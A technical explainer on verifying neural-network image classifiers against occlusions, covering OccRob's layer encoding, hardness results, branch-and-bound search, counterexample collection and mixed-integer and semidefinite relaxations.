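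With 200 first-layer units, a position needs up to 401 test colours. Trying every level from 0 to 255 takes only 256 runs, so the algorithm may save no runs on an ordinary grey image. It could save more on colour images, where c has three components. Each unit then switches on or off across a plane in the three-dimensional space of colours. 200 planes divide that space into at most 1,333,501 regions, far fewer than the nearly 17 million possible colours. With k independent colours, the number of regions is on the order of Nᵏ, which is polynomial if k is constant, but not if every pixel in a growing window has its own colour.

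### The same line through a ReLU network

As c goes from 0 to 1 with the window fixed in place, the image moves along a straight line from a version with a black window to one with a white window. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, describe how to compute exactly what a ReLU network does along any such line. Their algorithm, ExactLine, finds the points where the input to a first-layer ReLU crosses zero and cuts the line there. Within each piece, the outputs of that layer are linear in c, so the algorithm can cut the line again where the next layer's ReLU inputs cross zero. After the last layer, every score is a linear function of c on each piece.

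A search for counterexamples only has to run the network at the ends of each piece. Within a piece, the gap between the original label's score and any rival's is a straight line in c. The margin is the smallest of these gaps, and the smallest of several straight lines is always lowest at one end of an interval, so if the margin is positive at both ends, it is positive throughout the piece.

This is nearly the same procedure as for binarized networks, but the number of pieces can be far larger. A sign unit reduces the colour to one bit, and later layers can't recover the lost information, whereas a ReLU passes on the value itself, so later layers can add more bends to the graph. For example, as c goes from 0 to 1, the output of a layer that computes 2·ReLU(c) − 4·ReLU(c − ½) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Feeding that output into an identical layer gives a graph with two peaks and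 four straight pieces, and each further layer doubles the number of pieces. Thirty layers contain only 60 ReLUs but produce more than a billion pieces. Sotoudeh and Thakur's general bound for l layers of d ReLUs is on the order of dˡ pieces, which is polynomial in d for a fixed number of layers but exponential in the depth.

Some cleverer method might avoid listing the pieces, so a large number of them doesn't prove that the problem is hard. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that no such method works in general unless P = NP. The problem it studies is to decide whether a ReLU network with a single input between 0 and 1 can produce a specified kind of output, such as a score above a threshold. This is NP-complete for networks with four units in each hidden layer and no limit on the number of layers. With one unit per layer, it can be solved in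 polynomial time, and the cases of two and three are open. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves a similar result for networks with four inputs and four units per layer.

The proof encodes a true-or-false value for every variable in a 3-SAT formula as a single number, which is the network's input. In base 4, this number has one digit per variable, 1 for true and 3 for false. Part of the network tests whether the input is close to a number of this form, and the rest reads the digits one by one and evaluates the formula's clauses.

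Froese and colleagues also prove hardness for a single input when depth is unlimited. Neither they nor Bournez and colleagues consider occlusion, but their results apply to it. Suppose a network ignores every pixel except one inside the window. That pixel's value is the colour c, so the network can be any of these hard one-input networks, and finding a colour that changes its label is NP-hard.

The same idea fills the gap in OccRob's proof. As a black window slides gradually across one pixel of a white image, the pixel takes every value from 1 to 0, so a network that depends only on this pixel can again be given any input in that range. Finding a bad position is therefore NP-hard when fractional positions are allowed, depth is unlimited, and ties count as failures. OccRob's conclusion is right in that setting, though not for the reason given in the paper. For any fixed number of layers, Froese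 and colleagues' algorithm solves the problem in polynomial time, since the position has only two coordinates.

The hard cases need an input with many digits. An ordinary pixel has 256 = 4⁴ levels, so it can hold only about four base-4 digits, enough to encode 16 assignments.

Trained networks also seem to stay far below the worst case. Sotoudeh and Thakur ran ExactLine on three convolutional networks, along lines from a black image to CIFAR-10 photographs. The lines broke into an average of about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,000 pieces on the three networks. These lines change every pixel, so a line that changes only 25 pixels would probably have fewer pieces. ExactLine often finished in seconds, even on networks with over 60,000 units, because most ReLUs never switched along the line.

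An exact analysis can also find failures between samples. On a network for aircraft collision avoidance, ExactLine found a stretch of "strong left" advice that evenly spaced samples had missed inside a region of "weak left". Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest searching lines this way for counterexamples before starting a slower, complete verifier.

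## Turning occlusions into network layers so that a solver returns a pattern

An exact search along a single line works if the window stays in place and its pixels share one colour. If the window can move, or each covered pixel can change separately, the possible inputs no longer lie on one line and the search needs a general verifier. Most verifiers require the allowed inputs to form a box, with separate lower and upper limits for each input number. Like a norm ball, a box of pixel values can't confine the changes to one window.

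OccRob avoids this problem by changing the inputs. Guo and colleagues build a small network that takes a window's position and colouring and outputs the occluded image, then connect it to the front of the classifier. A position does fit in a box, since the row and column on a 28 × 28 image each lie between 1 and 28. An existing verifier can therefore search the joined network, and any inputs it finds that change the label describe the occlusion.

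### The direct encoding

A more obvious approach is to describe the occluded image x′ to an SMT solver pixel by pixel. For every pixel, the description contains a condition of this form:

(the window covers the pixel, and x′ᵢⱼ follows from the occlusion function) or (the window misses the pixel, and x′ᵢⱼ = xᵢⱼ).

As in any SMT check, the remaining constraints are the classifier's equations and the requirement that some other label score at least as high as the original one.

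This encoding is correct but slow. A 28 × 28 image produces 784 either-or conditions, all of which depend on the unknown position, and the solver must handle them along with the classifier's ReLUs. Guo and colleagues could not use the encoding for multiform occlusions. For uniform ones, the solver ran out of time on almost every task, even with their smallest network, until they added the same kinds of acceleration that OccRob uses.

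The OccRob paper attributes the method's advantage partly to its smaller number of constraints and partly to Marabou, a solver that can use a network's structure to determine whether ReLUs are active or inactive before it splits any cases. A general solver given the same equations as a list of conditions cannot do this.

### The added layers

Suppose the window's top-left corner is at row a and column b, and the window is h rows high and w columns wide. For each row i, the first added layer computes

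ReLU(a − i) and ReLU(i + 1 − a − h).

ReLU(a − i) measures how far row i lies above the window, and ReLU(i + 1 − a − h) measures how far it lies below. Both are zero for a row inside the window. The second layer subtracts them from 1:

rᵢ = ReLU(1 − ReLU(a − i) − ReLU(i + 1 − a − h)).

This makes rᵢ equal to 1 for a covered row, 0 for a row outside the window, and a fraction for a row the window's edge partly covers. The same two layers compute a value cⱼ for each column in the same way.

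The third layer turns these values into a cover factor for every pixel:

sᵢⱼ = ReLU(rᵢ + cⱼ − 1).

At a whole-pixel position, s is 1 where the window covers both the row and the column, and 0 elsewhere. OccRob handles only rectangular windows because this step tests rows and columns separately, which is not enough to describe a triangle or a circle.

The fourth layer applies the colour. For a uniform occlusion with colour μ, it computes

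x′ᵢⱼ = xᵢⱼ + (μ − xᵢⱼ)sᵢⱼ,

which is the occlusion function with its terms rearranged. The original image doesn't change during a check, so xᵢⱼ is a constant and μ − xᵢⱼ is an ordinary weight. The colour is a constant as well, so the verifier searches over positions only, and checking a different grey requires new weights. That costs little, because building the layers takes almost no time compared with verification.

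For a multiform occlusion, the colouring becomes part of the search. Each pixel in the window gets its own change δ, between −ε and ε, as an extra input. The output should be x + sδ, but s and δ are both unknown, and a ReLU network can't multiply two unknowns exactly. OccRob instead uses two more ReLUs per pixel and subtracts one from the other:

ReLU(s + δ − 1) − ReLU(s − δ − 1).

If s = 1, this equals ReLU(δ) − ReLU(−δ), which is δ. If s = 0, both terms are zero because δ lies between −1 and 1. The result is exactly sδ at every whole-pixel position.

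On a 28 × 28 greyscale image, these formulas need 952 ReLUs for a uniform occlusion and 2,520 for a multiform one. The classifiers in the experiments have between 70 and 1,300, so the added part is often larger than the classifier. The size of the added part depends only on the image, not on the classifier.

Guo and colleagues prove that the classifier is robust to the chosen occlusions exactly when the joined network keeps the original label for every a and b in range. The range includes the last row and column, so the window can hang over the bottom or right edge of the image. A 5 × 5 window therefore has 784 whole-pixel positions on a 28 × 28 image, and it lies entirely inside the image at 576 of them.

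### A failure between two pixels

The paper illustrates the layers with an image of four pixels. Pixels 1 and 2, in the top row, have brightness 0.4 and 0.6, and pixels 3 and 4, in the bottom row, have brightness 0.55 and 0.72. The window is a single black pixel, so h = w = 1 and μ = 0. The table shows each layer's output when the window is at row 1, column 2, and after it moves down half a pixel.

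| Output | a = 1, b = 2 | a = 1.5, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance above the window, rows 1 and 2 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0 |
| Distance below the window, rows 1 and 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 0.5 |
| Row cover r | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Column cover c | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Pixel cover s | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5 |
| Image x′ | 0.4, 0, 0.55, 0.72 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.55, 0.36 |

At a = 1, the window blackens pixel 2. At a = 1.5, it covers half of pixel 2 and half of pixel 4, so each pixel loses half its brightness.

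The paper's example has no classifier, but a very simple one is enough to show how a counterexample arises. Let label B always score 0.5, and let label A score the brightness of pixel 2 or pixel 4, whichever is higher. One ReLU is enough to write this:

max(x₂, x₄) = x₄ + ReLU(x₂ − x₄).

The margin of A over B is then max(x₂, x₄) − 0.5. On the original image it is 0.72 − 0.5 = 0.22, so the label is A. Covering pixel 1, 2 or 3 leaves the margin at 0.22, because pixel 4 keeps its brightness. Covering pixel 4 reduces the margin to 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. The label is still A at all four whole-pixel positions, so someone who tested only those positions would conclude that one black pixel can't change the label.

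At a = 1.5 and b = 2, the margin is 0.36 − 0.5 = −0.14 and the label changes to B. The classifier needs only one of the two right-hand pixels to be bright, but a window between them dims both.

A solver doesn't have to guess the value 1.5. With b = 2 and a between 1 and 2, the added layers reduce to x₂ = 0.6(a − 1) and x₄ = 0.72(2 − a). The classifier's ReLU then gives two cases:

- If x₂ ≥ x₄, then a is at least 1.545. The margin is 0.6(a − 1) − 0.5, which is zero or negative up to a = 1.833.
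- If x₂ < x₄, then a is below 1.545. The margin is 0.72(2 − a) − 0.5, which is zero or negative from a = 1.306.

Every a from 1.306 to 1.833 is therefore a counterexample. The solver stops at the first one it finds, which may not be the worst. In this example the lowest margin is −0.173, at a = 1.545.

If b can vary too, the counterexamples fill a triangle that makes up about 7% of all positions. Testing in half-pixel steps would have found this failure, but could miss a smaller region.

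### From the solver's values to a picture

For a satisfiable query, the solver returns a value for every variable in the joined network, including the hidden units, but the inputs alone describe the occlusion. In the example, these are a = 1.5, b = 2, h = 1 and w = 1, together with the fixed colour μ = 0.

To confirm the counterexample, one checks that these values are within the permitted ranges, computes the image from the occlusion function, and runs the original classifier on it. Here the image is [0.4, 0.3, 0.55, 0.36], A scores 0.36, B scores 0.5, and the label is B. Computing the image separately is better than copying it from the solver's output because it can also reveal a mistake in the added layers or a rounding error in the solver.

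The result may not look like the intended occlusion. This "black pixel" produces no black in the image, only two pixels at half brightness. A photograph can look much the same where the edge of a black sticker crosses a pixel, because each camera pixel records the average light over a small area.

At the window's corners, OccRob's cover factor differs from such an average. If a window covers a fraction r of a pixel's height and c of its width, it covers r × c of its area, but OccRob uses r + c − 1, or zero if that is negative. When the one-pixel window lies exactly in the middle of the four-pixel image (a = b = 1.5), it covers a quarter of each pixel's area, yet r + c − 1 is zero for all four, so the image doesn't change. This happens because Guo and colleagues' definition adds horizontal and vertical distances. For larger windows, only the cover factors of the four corner pixels are affected,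 each by at most 0.25. The difference probably matters little for a 5 × 5 window and much more for a 1 × 1 one.

Multiform occlusions between pixels have a more serious problem. The paper's encoding computes the product sδ exactly, using logarithms and exponentials. Marabou doesn't support these, so the program uses ReLU(s + δ − 1) and its counterpart for negative changes even at fractional positions. For s = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the product is 0.05 but the ReLU gives 0.

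With this substitute, a partly covered pixel can change only if s is greater than 1 − ε. When a window lies between two rows, it covers fractions of its top and bottom edge rows that add up to 1. If ε is 0.5 or less, at most one of these rows can change, and the same holds for the left and right edge columns. All the changed pixels then fit inside a window of the original size at a whole-pixel position, where OccRob already allows the same changes. The experiments used ε from 0.05 to 0.40, so moving the window between pixels could not have added any new multiform images to the check.

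Counterexamples remain valid, because the substitute never produces a larger change than the definition permits. A proof of robustness, however, doesn't cover multiform occlusions between pixels. A 5 × 5 window between pixels touches at most 6 × 6 pixels, so a proof for 6 × 6 windows at whole-pixel positions, with the same ε, is enough to cover it.

### Splitting the search

OccRob divides the range of rows and the range of columns into intervals and sends Marabou a separate query for each combination. Together the queries cover every position, and a computer with many cores can run them in parallel.

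Smaller ranges also make each query much easier. Suppose a query restricts a to values between 12 and 13 and b to values between 7 and 8. Then a − i is never negative for rows up to 12 and never positive for rows from 13 on, so the sign of every such term is known in advance. The same reasoning applied to the other formulas shows that, of the 952 ReLUs added for a uniform occlusion, only the four for the window's corner pixels remain undecided. The classifier is also easier to analyse, because with a 5 × 5 window at most 36 of its 784 input pixels can differ from the original, so more of its own ReLUs are likely to stay on one side of zero.

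OccRob also makes a separate query for each wrong label. For a handwritten 7, one query searches for an occlusion that makes the network classify the image as a 3, and another for one that makes it a 9. OccRob starts with the wrong label to which the network gives the highest probability on the original image, and stops as soon as it finds a counterexample. This technique, called "eager falsification", comes from *Eager Falsification for Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2021).

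Both techniques help most when a counterexample exists, because a single query that finds one disproves robustness. A proof of robustness requires every query to finish without finding one. If the positions on a 28 × 28 image are divided into 27 × 27 cells and there are nine wrong labels, a proof requires 6,561 results, while the first query may find a counterexample if one exists. The order of the labels does not change the total work for a robust image, but splitting the query by label can still help, since nine simple queries may take less time than one that considers all nine labels together.

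When a query reaches the time limit, the published algorithm for eager falsification records the failure and goes on to the next label. A counterexample found later still disproves robustness, but if none is found, the answer is "unknown".

Guo, Wan and colleagues warn that the network's probabilities on the original image are not always a good guide to which label to try first. In one of their examples, a network gives an image of a 7 a 15% probability of being a 3 and a 6% probability of being a 9. With moderate noise over the whole image, the most likely wrong label is 3, but with more noise it is 9. They therefore order the wrong labels by "affinity". They compute a range for each label's score over all the allowed images, and a wrong label's affinity is its highest possible score minus the right label's lowest possible score. If the affinity is negative, the network can never choose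 that label over the right one, so the program can skip it.

In another example, the right label scores between 1 and 14. A wrong label with a range of 4 to 24 has an affinity of 24 − 1 = 23, and one with a range of −4 to 8 has an affinity of 8 − 1 = 7. A third has a range of −11 to 0, which is entirely below the right label's minimum of 1, so it doesn't need to be checked.

OccRob uses the simpler order, by probability. A poor order can waste time but can't produce a wrong answer. Occlusion seems likely to make ordering by probability a poor choice in some cases. For example, covering part of an 8 might make it look like a 3 even if the network's second choice for the complete digit was 9.

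Skipping labels can save far more time than ordering them well. Guo, Wan and colleagues added their method to four verifiers and tested them on whole-image noise, measuring the gain as the time saved divided by the time still needed. The gain reached 218 for DeepZ, which had not previously skipped impossible labels, but only 4.55 for Neurify, which already skipped them and so gained from ordering alone. The largest gains came with small amounts of noise, where the method could rule out many labels immediately. These figures don't apply to OccRob, which checks a different kind of change and orders labels without computing their ranges.

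### What the experiments found

Guo and colleagues tested OccRob on six fully connected ReLU networks, three for MNIST digits and three for GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. They ran the program on a 32-core computer.

The multiform experiment used the medium-sized network for each dataset, with 2 × 2 and 5 × 5 windows. OccRob found counterexamples for 2 of 30 MNIST images with a 2 × 2 window and ε = 0.05, and for 22 of 30 with a 5 × 5 window and ε = 0.40. It took about 12 seconds on non-robust images in the first setting and 97 in the second, compared with about 120 and 340 seconds on robust images. Some of these times exceed 60 seconds because OccRob's 60-second limit applies to each query, and one image needs many queries.

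Some increase in failures was to be expected, since the harder settings include every occlusion in the easier ones. The failure rate at each setting is more informative, but 30 images give only a rough estimate of it. If they were a random sample, 22 failures would be consistent with a true rate from about 54% to 88%, but they were the first 30 in the dataset. For GTSRB, the published counts add up to 21 images per setting, although the team reports using 30 from each dataset.

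A second experiment compared OccRob with the direct encoding on uniform occlusions. OccRob was up to 30 times faster and rarely timed out. The direct encoding timed out on 8% of the tasks for the small MNIST network and on over 70% for the two medium-sized networks, and it could not verify the two large ones at all.

This shows that the added layers are a much better way to give the problem to a solver, but not that a solver is the best way to find the counterexamples. The experiments don't compare the solver with an attack or with plain testing. At the apparent speed of Mohapatra and colleagues' brute-force check, testing a uniform occlusion at all 784 whole-pixel positions would take about a tenth of a second, so for uniform occlusions OccRob adds only the search of positions between whole pixels. For multiform occlusions, it is unknown how many of the 22 failures an ordinary attack would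 also have found.

A third experiment measured the effect of the two acceleration techniques by removing each in turn, using the medium-sized GTSRB network and multiform occlusions. The paper contradicts itself about the results. Its description of the method credits label ordering with speed-ups of up to 8 times for robust images and 24 times for non-robust ones. Its report of the experiment credits those same figures to splitting the positions and gives label ordering a speed-up of up to 5 times. The second account is more plausible because it accompanies the measurements and also mentions that splitting greatly reduced time-outs. In both accounts, the gain is larger when a counterexample exists.

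The largest network had only 1,300 ReLUs, and none had convolutional layers, which are standard in image recognition. These limits come mainly from the verifier. The added layers output an ordinary image, so in principle they can be placed before any classifier the verifier can handle. Guo and colleagues leave other kinds of network and the use of counterexamples for repair to future work.

### Later tools with the same idea

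Few researchers seem to have taken up OccRob. The Hebrew University's record of the paper by Guo and colleagues showed 11 citations in May 2026, more than three years after publication. Goyal and Dutta's work on binarized networks doesn't extend the encoding. No later tool appears to use a solver to search for the position of an occluding window.

The idea of putting a perturbation in front of a classifier as extra layers has had more success with other kinds of change. *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2026) presents VeriS, which uses it for blurred images, filtered sound and stretched or compressed signals. For blur, a single input z controls the strength:

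x′ = x + z(blurred x − x).

This has the same form as OccRob's fourth layer, except that the blurred image replaces the covering colour and a single value z replaces the cover map. For stretched signals, VeriS uses ReLU(1 − ReLU(k) − ReLU(−k)), where k is a distance between two points in the signal. OccRob's row test reduces to the same function when the window is one pixel high.

Using NeuralSAT as its verifier, VeriS solved 4,289 of 5,508 problems (78%) in at most 60 seconds each. On the image classifiers, which included residual networks with up to about 55,000 units, it found counterexamples for 17 of 540 problems when z could go up to 0.1 and for 294 of 540 when z could go up to 1. These results show that verifiers can handle layers added in front of much larger networks than OccRob's, although they concern blur rather than occlusion.

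Two of its results support choices that OccRob made. With α,β-CROWN as the verifier, splitting the range of z solved 95% of the low-pass filter problems, while splitting on the network's ReLUs solved 39%. OccRob uses the same strategy when it divides the positions, but with two inputs instead of one. The way the layers were written also affected how many problems were solved. On stretched signals, VeriS solved none of 1,944 problems when it used absolute values and separate layers for multiplication and addition. It solved 947 with those layers merged and each absolute value |k| replaced by ReLU(k) + ReLU(−k), although both versions compute the same function.

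The VeriS experiments also tested verification without the added layers. Each number in the input had its own range, wide enough to include every blurred or filtered version, and the verifier could set each number separately. On 3,564 problems, this produced 3,546 supposed counterexamples and no proofs. VeriS's developers regard those counterexamples as spurious because they don't satisfy the conditions for blurring or filtering. With the added layers, VeriS found 760 counterexamples, all of them allowed changes, and proved 2,582 cases robust.

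*Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (Duong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to occlusion. Its tool, VeriDou, adds one linear layer that combines blur with independent noise, and a mask determines which pixels the noise may change. With the blur switched off and a 5 × 5 square as the mask, this would be a multiform occlusion at one fixed position. But the mask is constant, so covering a 28 × 28 image would take 576 separate checks, one for each position inside the frame. The masks in the experiments covered half or all of the image, so the results don't measure robustness to occlusion.

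## Other ways to search, and what each returns when robustness fails

VeriDou would need 576 separate checks, but any standard verifier can handle each one, because the allowed images form a box once the window's position is fixed. Other methods put all the positions into one problem and have a solver search them. The methods differ most in what they produce when the network isn't robust. Some return an occlusion that anyone can confirm by running the network once, while others only fail to find a proof of robustness.

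### One query per position

For a patch at a known position, each covered pixel in the box can range from 0 to 1, and every other pixel is fixed at its original value. For a multiform occlusion, each covered pixel ranges from x − ε to x + ε, where x is its original value, within the limits of 0 and 1. A uniform occlusion of unknown colour requires adding the occlusion function as a layer, which is linear because the cover factors are constant when the position is known.

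The query already specifies the window. If the verifier finds a misclassified image in the box, the covered pixel values can be read off that image, so a failed check gives a fully specified occlusion.

Verifiers often run an attack before attempting a proof. *Optimization and Abstraction* (2019) presents an early tool of this kind, Charon, which combines a gradient-based search for counterexamples with a search for a proof. In the experiments in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025), NeuralSAT runs a random attack first to find the easy failures. For occlusions, it makes sense to attack all 576 positions before trying to prove robustness at any of them, because one successful attack shows that the image is not robust.

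### Branch and bound as a search

When the attack finds nothing, the verifier usually uses a relaxation, a simpler problem that allows everything the original allows and more. A proof of robustness for the relaxation also holds for the real network, but a violation found in the relaxation may not occur in the real network.

The toy network with a single pixel p shows how this happens. Label B scores ReLU(p − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − p), and label A now always scores 0.4. Each ReLU's input t lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A common relaxation allows any output from max(0, t) up to (t + 0.5)/2, the straight line joining the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The two upper limits are then p/2 and (1 − p)/2, which add up to 0.5, so B can score 0.5 in the relaxed problem whatever p is. The lowest relaxed margin is therefore −0.1 at every p, and the solver may well return p = 0.5, the pixel's original value.

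On the real network, B scores 0 at p = 0.5 and the label stays A, so this counterexample is spurious. It violates robustness only in the relaxed problem. A counterexample is also spurious if the relaxation included its image even though that image isn't an allowed occlusion.

A network can still have a real counterexample when the verifier finds a spurious one. Here, splitting on the first ReLU leads to the real counterexample at p = 1, because the verifier no longer has to relax anything when p ≥ 0.5.

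Tightening a relaxation after a spurious counterexample is called refinement. Once the verifier has split every undecided ReLU, each remaining case is linear and any violation in it is real, so branch and bound is complete. Refinement can also apply to the whole network. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) replaces the network with a much smaller one that over-approximates it, and restores detail when a counterexample is spurious.

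The order in which a verifier examines the cases does not change the final answer, but it can greatly affect how soon the verifier finds a counterexample. Ordinary branch and bound takes the cases in the order it created them. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents ABONN, which first examines the cases most likely to contain a counterexample. In the paper's example, the relaxed bound for the whole problem is −2.7, with a spurious counterexample. Splitting the problem produces two cases with bounds of −2.52 and −2.65, each again with a spurious counterexample. ABONN splits the second case next, because its bound is further below zero, and finds a real counterexample after examining two fewer cases than the ordinary method.

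ABONN gives each unresolved case the score

λ × depth/K + (1 − λ) × p̂/p̂ₘᵢₙ

where p̂ is the relaxed bound, p̂ₘᵢₙ is the lowest such bound, depth is the number of splits so far and K is the number of ReLUs. Depth counts in a case's favour because each split removes some of the relaxation, so a violation that survives many splits is more likely to be real. With the default λ of 0.5, however, depth has very little weight in a large network. In one with 4,852 ReLUs, ten splits add only about 0.001 to the score, so the ranking depends almost entirely on the bounds. Since the bounds can mislead, ABONN also spends some of its time on branches it has rarely visited.

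On that network, a CIFAR-10 classifier, ABONN solved 106 of 115 problems within 1,000 seconds each, while the ordinary search order solved 27 and α,β-CROWN solved 32. On the smaller of two MNIST networks, ABONN solved slightly fewer problems than either. Fukuda and colleagues also separated the results by outcome for two of their networks. The gains were clearest where a counterexample existed, as expected, since ABONN mainly changes the order of the search.

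Zhang and colleagues use the same score in a tool called Oliva, which has two versions. The greedy version always follows the highest score. The other is based on simulated annealing, an optimisation technique that makes many random choices at first and fewer as the search goes on. Out of 690 problems, the greedy version solved 539 and the annealing version 510, compared with 343 for NeuralSAT and 307 for α,β-CROWN. The annealing version solved 11 problems that the greedy version did not, so a second method can be worth trying when the first runs out of time.

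All these problems concerned whole-image noise. Zhang and colleagues chose noise levels at which the ordinary method needed at least one split, which excluded the easiest cases. An occlusion check that queries each position separately could use the same idea and check positions in order of relaxed bound, lowest first, but these experiments don't show how much time that would save.

### Collecting many counterexamples

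Most verifiers stop at the first counterexample. VeRAPAk can carry on and classify the rest of the box. Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, describe its main loop, which keeps a queue of regions whose status is unknown:

1. Take a region from the queue. If it contains a known counterexample, divide it so that the counterexample sits in a small piece of its own, send that piece to the verifier and put the rest back in the queue.
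2. If it contains no known counterexample, send the whole region to the verifier.
3. If the verifier can't decide, divide the region, attack each piece, and return the pieces to the queue.

VeRAPAk runs every image that the attack proposes on the real network and keeps only those that violate robustness, so its counterexamples are not spurious. According to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022), the version in that contest was meant to produce as many counterexamples as possible, spread evenly over the input region. In an earlier master's thesis, Smith (2020) combined attacks with partitioning of the input.

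For a window in a fixed position, the result would be a collection of colourings that cause an error. Halving the range of every pixel in a 5 × 5 window produces 2²⁵, or about 34 million, boxes, so VeRAPAk divides only a chosen number of dimensions at a time, typically the widest first. Halving five pixel ranges, for example, gives 32 boxes.

If a region crosses the boundary between two labels, the verifier may return "unknown" for every piece, however small, and a poorly designed program would keep dividing the region forever. Davis and colleagues used Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs by computer, to prove that the partitioning stops even if the attack and the verifier never reach a conclusion. The proof assumes exact real numbers, but the program rounds, so they also tested the program on automatically generated cases. Rounding threatens VeRAPAk's claims of safety more than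 its counterexamples, because the counterexamples come from actual runs of the network.

### Making the position a variable

A mixed-integer program can search all the positions at once. Give each possible window w a variable g_w that is 1 if the occlusion uses that window and 0 otherwise. For a patch, the conditions on the altered image x′ are

Σ g_w = 1

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ Σ g_w, summed over the windows that cover pixel i

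0 ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ 1.

The first line selects exactly one window. The second lets pixels inside that window take any valid value and keeps all other pixels fixed. Multiplying the right-hand side of the second line by ε turns the patch into a multiform occlusion.

The program must also describe the network. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks’ Global Robustness*, set out the standard encoding, which comes from Tjeng and colleagues. If a ReLU has input t, known to lie between l and u, its output z satisfies

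z ≥ 0, z ≥ t, z ≤ u·a, z ≤ t − l(1 − a),

where a is 0 or 1. Setting a = 0 forces z to be 0, and setting a = 1 forces z to equal t. The encoding is exact, so the only approximation left is rounding in the solver.

The four-pixel image from the OccRob example shows what a solution contains. Label A scores the brighter of the two right-hand pixels, 0.6 and 0.72, and label B always scores 0.5. Suppose a patch covers one whole column. The solver maximises B's score minus A's:

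- With the left column selected, the right-hand pixels stay as they are and the difference is 0.5 − 0.72 = −0.22.
- With the right column selected, both of its pixels can drop to 0 and the difference is 0.5.

The optimal solution sets g to 1 for the right column and 0 for the left, with x′ = [0.4, 0, 0.55, 0], so it gives both the occlusion's position and the pixel values. If the solver runs to the optimum, it also returns the occlusion that changes the scores most, whereas OccRob's solver stops at the first counterexample it finds. However, these variables can only select from a finite list of windows, so they can't describe a window that slides continuously between pixels.

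Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's tool, VHAGaR, uses mixed-integer programming to search all possible images, rather than starting from a given one. It looks for the image that the network classifies most confidently before a specified change makes the network misclassify it. The change can be an occlusion or a patch, among others. One experiment blackens a 3 × 3 square at the centre and looks for an image that the network confidently classifies as a 2 before the change and as a 3 after it. VHAGaR found the exact maximum confidence within its three-hour limit, while the highest confidence that sampling found was only about a third of that.

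The program has to contain two copies of the network, one for the original image and one for the occluded image. VHAGaR reduces the computation by using the fact that a unit unaffected by the black square has the same output in both copies. Another occlusion search found the exact answer in 72 seconds on a network with 540 units. A solution contains both an image and its occluded version, but the image can be meaningless noise because the search isn't restricted to realistic pictures. The solution therefore proves that the network can fail under the occlusion, but perhaps not on a realistic image.

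### Relaxing the choice of position

Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, also begin with an exact program that has variables for the position. They divide the image into groups of pixels that don't overlap. Each group g has a variable G⁽ᵍ⁾ that is 0 or 1, and the conditions are

‖x′⁽ᵍ⁾ − x⁽ᵍ⁾‖₂ ≤ εG⁽ᵍ⁾ for every group, and Σ G⁽ᵍ⁾ = k.

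At most k groups can change, each by a Euclidean distance of at most ε. The exact program would be too slow for large networks, so it is relaxed in two stages.

The first stage relaxes the ReLUs. The equation z = ReLU(t) is equivalent to z ≥ 0, z ≥ t and z(z − t) = 0. The last condition is hard to handle because it multiplies unknowns. A semidefinite relaxation gives every product of two unknowns its own entry in a matrix P, so the condition becomes linear in those entries. If P comes from a real run of the network, it must have rank 1, meaning that all its rows are multiples of one row. The relaxation requires only that P be positive semidefinite, which is a weaker condition.

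The weaker requirement also admits averages of valid solutions. For example, a ReLU outputs 1 for an input of 1 and 0 for an input of −1. Averaging these two cases gives an input of 0 and an output of 0.5, but the real ReLU outputs 0 for that input. A solution built from such averages may give a high score to a label that the real network would never choose.

The second stage removes the choice of group. It replaces the conditions on G with a single "group-lasso" constraint:

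Σ ‖x′⁽ᵍ⁾ − x⁽ᵍ⁾‖₂ ≤ kε.

This limits the total change over all groups. With k = 1, the solver can change two groups by ε/2 each, even though an allowed attack changes only one. A solution can therefore be spurious in both senses, since the image may not fool the network and may not be an allowed occlusion.

For a single group, this is the tightest possible convex constraint, ignoring the limits of 0 and 1 on pixel values, because it admits exactly the averages of allowed changes. For larger k it is looser than necessary, because one group can use the entire limit of kε. Limiting each group to ε as well would tighten it without excluding any real attack.

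Nakagawa and colleagues measured the effect of the second stage on MNIST images reduced to 25 pixels, with one group of four pixels allowed to change. All three relaxations they tried ran in less than 3% of the time taken by the reference program, which kept the exact choice of group. Compared with that program at ε = 0.1, the group-lasso constraint raised the maximum score difference by an average of 0.34%, a single limit on the Euclidean size of the whole change raised it by 20.76%, and letting every group change at once raised it by 92.82%. The reference program already used relaxed ReLUs, so the group-lasso result could be more than 0.34% from the exact answer.

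The time saving is also less impressive than it looks. A 25-pixel image has at most nine such groups, and a relaxed program of this size took about 0.06 seconds. Solving one for each group should therefore take around half a second, compared with 23 seconds for the reference program on the same network. The paper argues against enumeration because its running time grows exponentially with the number of locations. For a single patch, however, enumeration needs one query per location. The growth becomes severe when several patches can appear together.

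On full MNIST images, the group-lasso method proved 91% of 100 images robust for a small network trained to resist attacks. The best of three existing methods, an exact mixed-integer verifier with a standard encoding, proved 70%. Each proof ruled out only one specified wrong label. On a larger network with ordinary training, two of the existing methods proved 84% and group-lasso proved 69%.

These percentages come from different tasks. The existing methods had to prove robustness to noise over the whole image, in a norm ball that contains every allowed one-group change. That is harder, so their lower scores don't show that they are worse at verifying patches. Where they scored 84%, they did better while proving a stronger property. A fairer test would run an existing method once for each group, which takes 196 queries on a 28 × 28 image.

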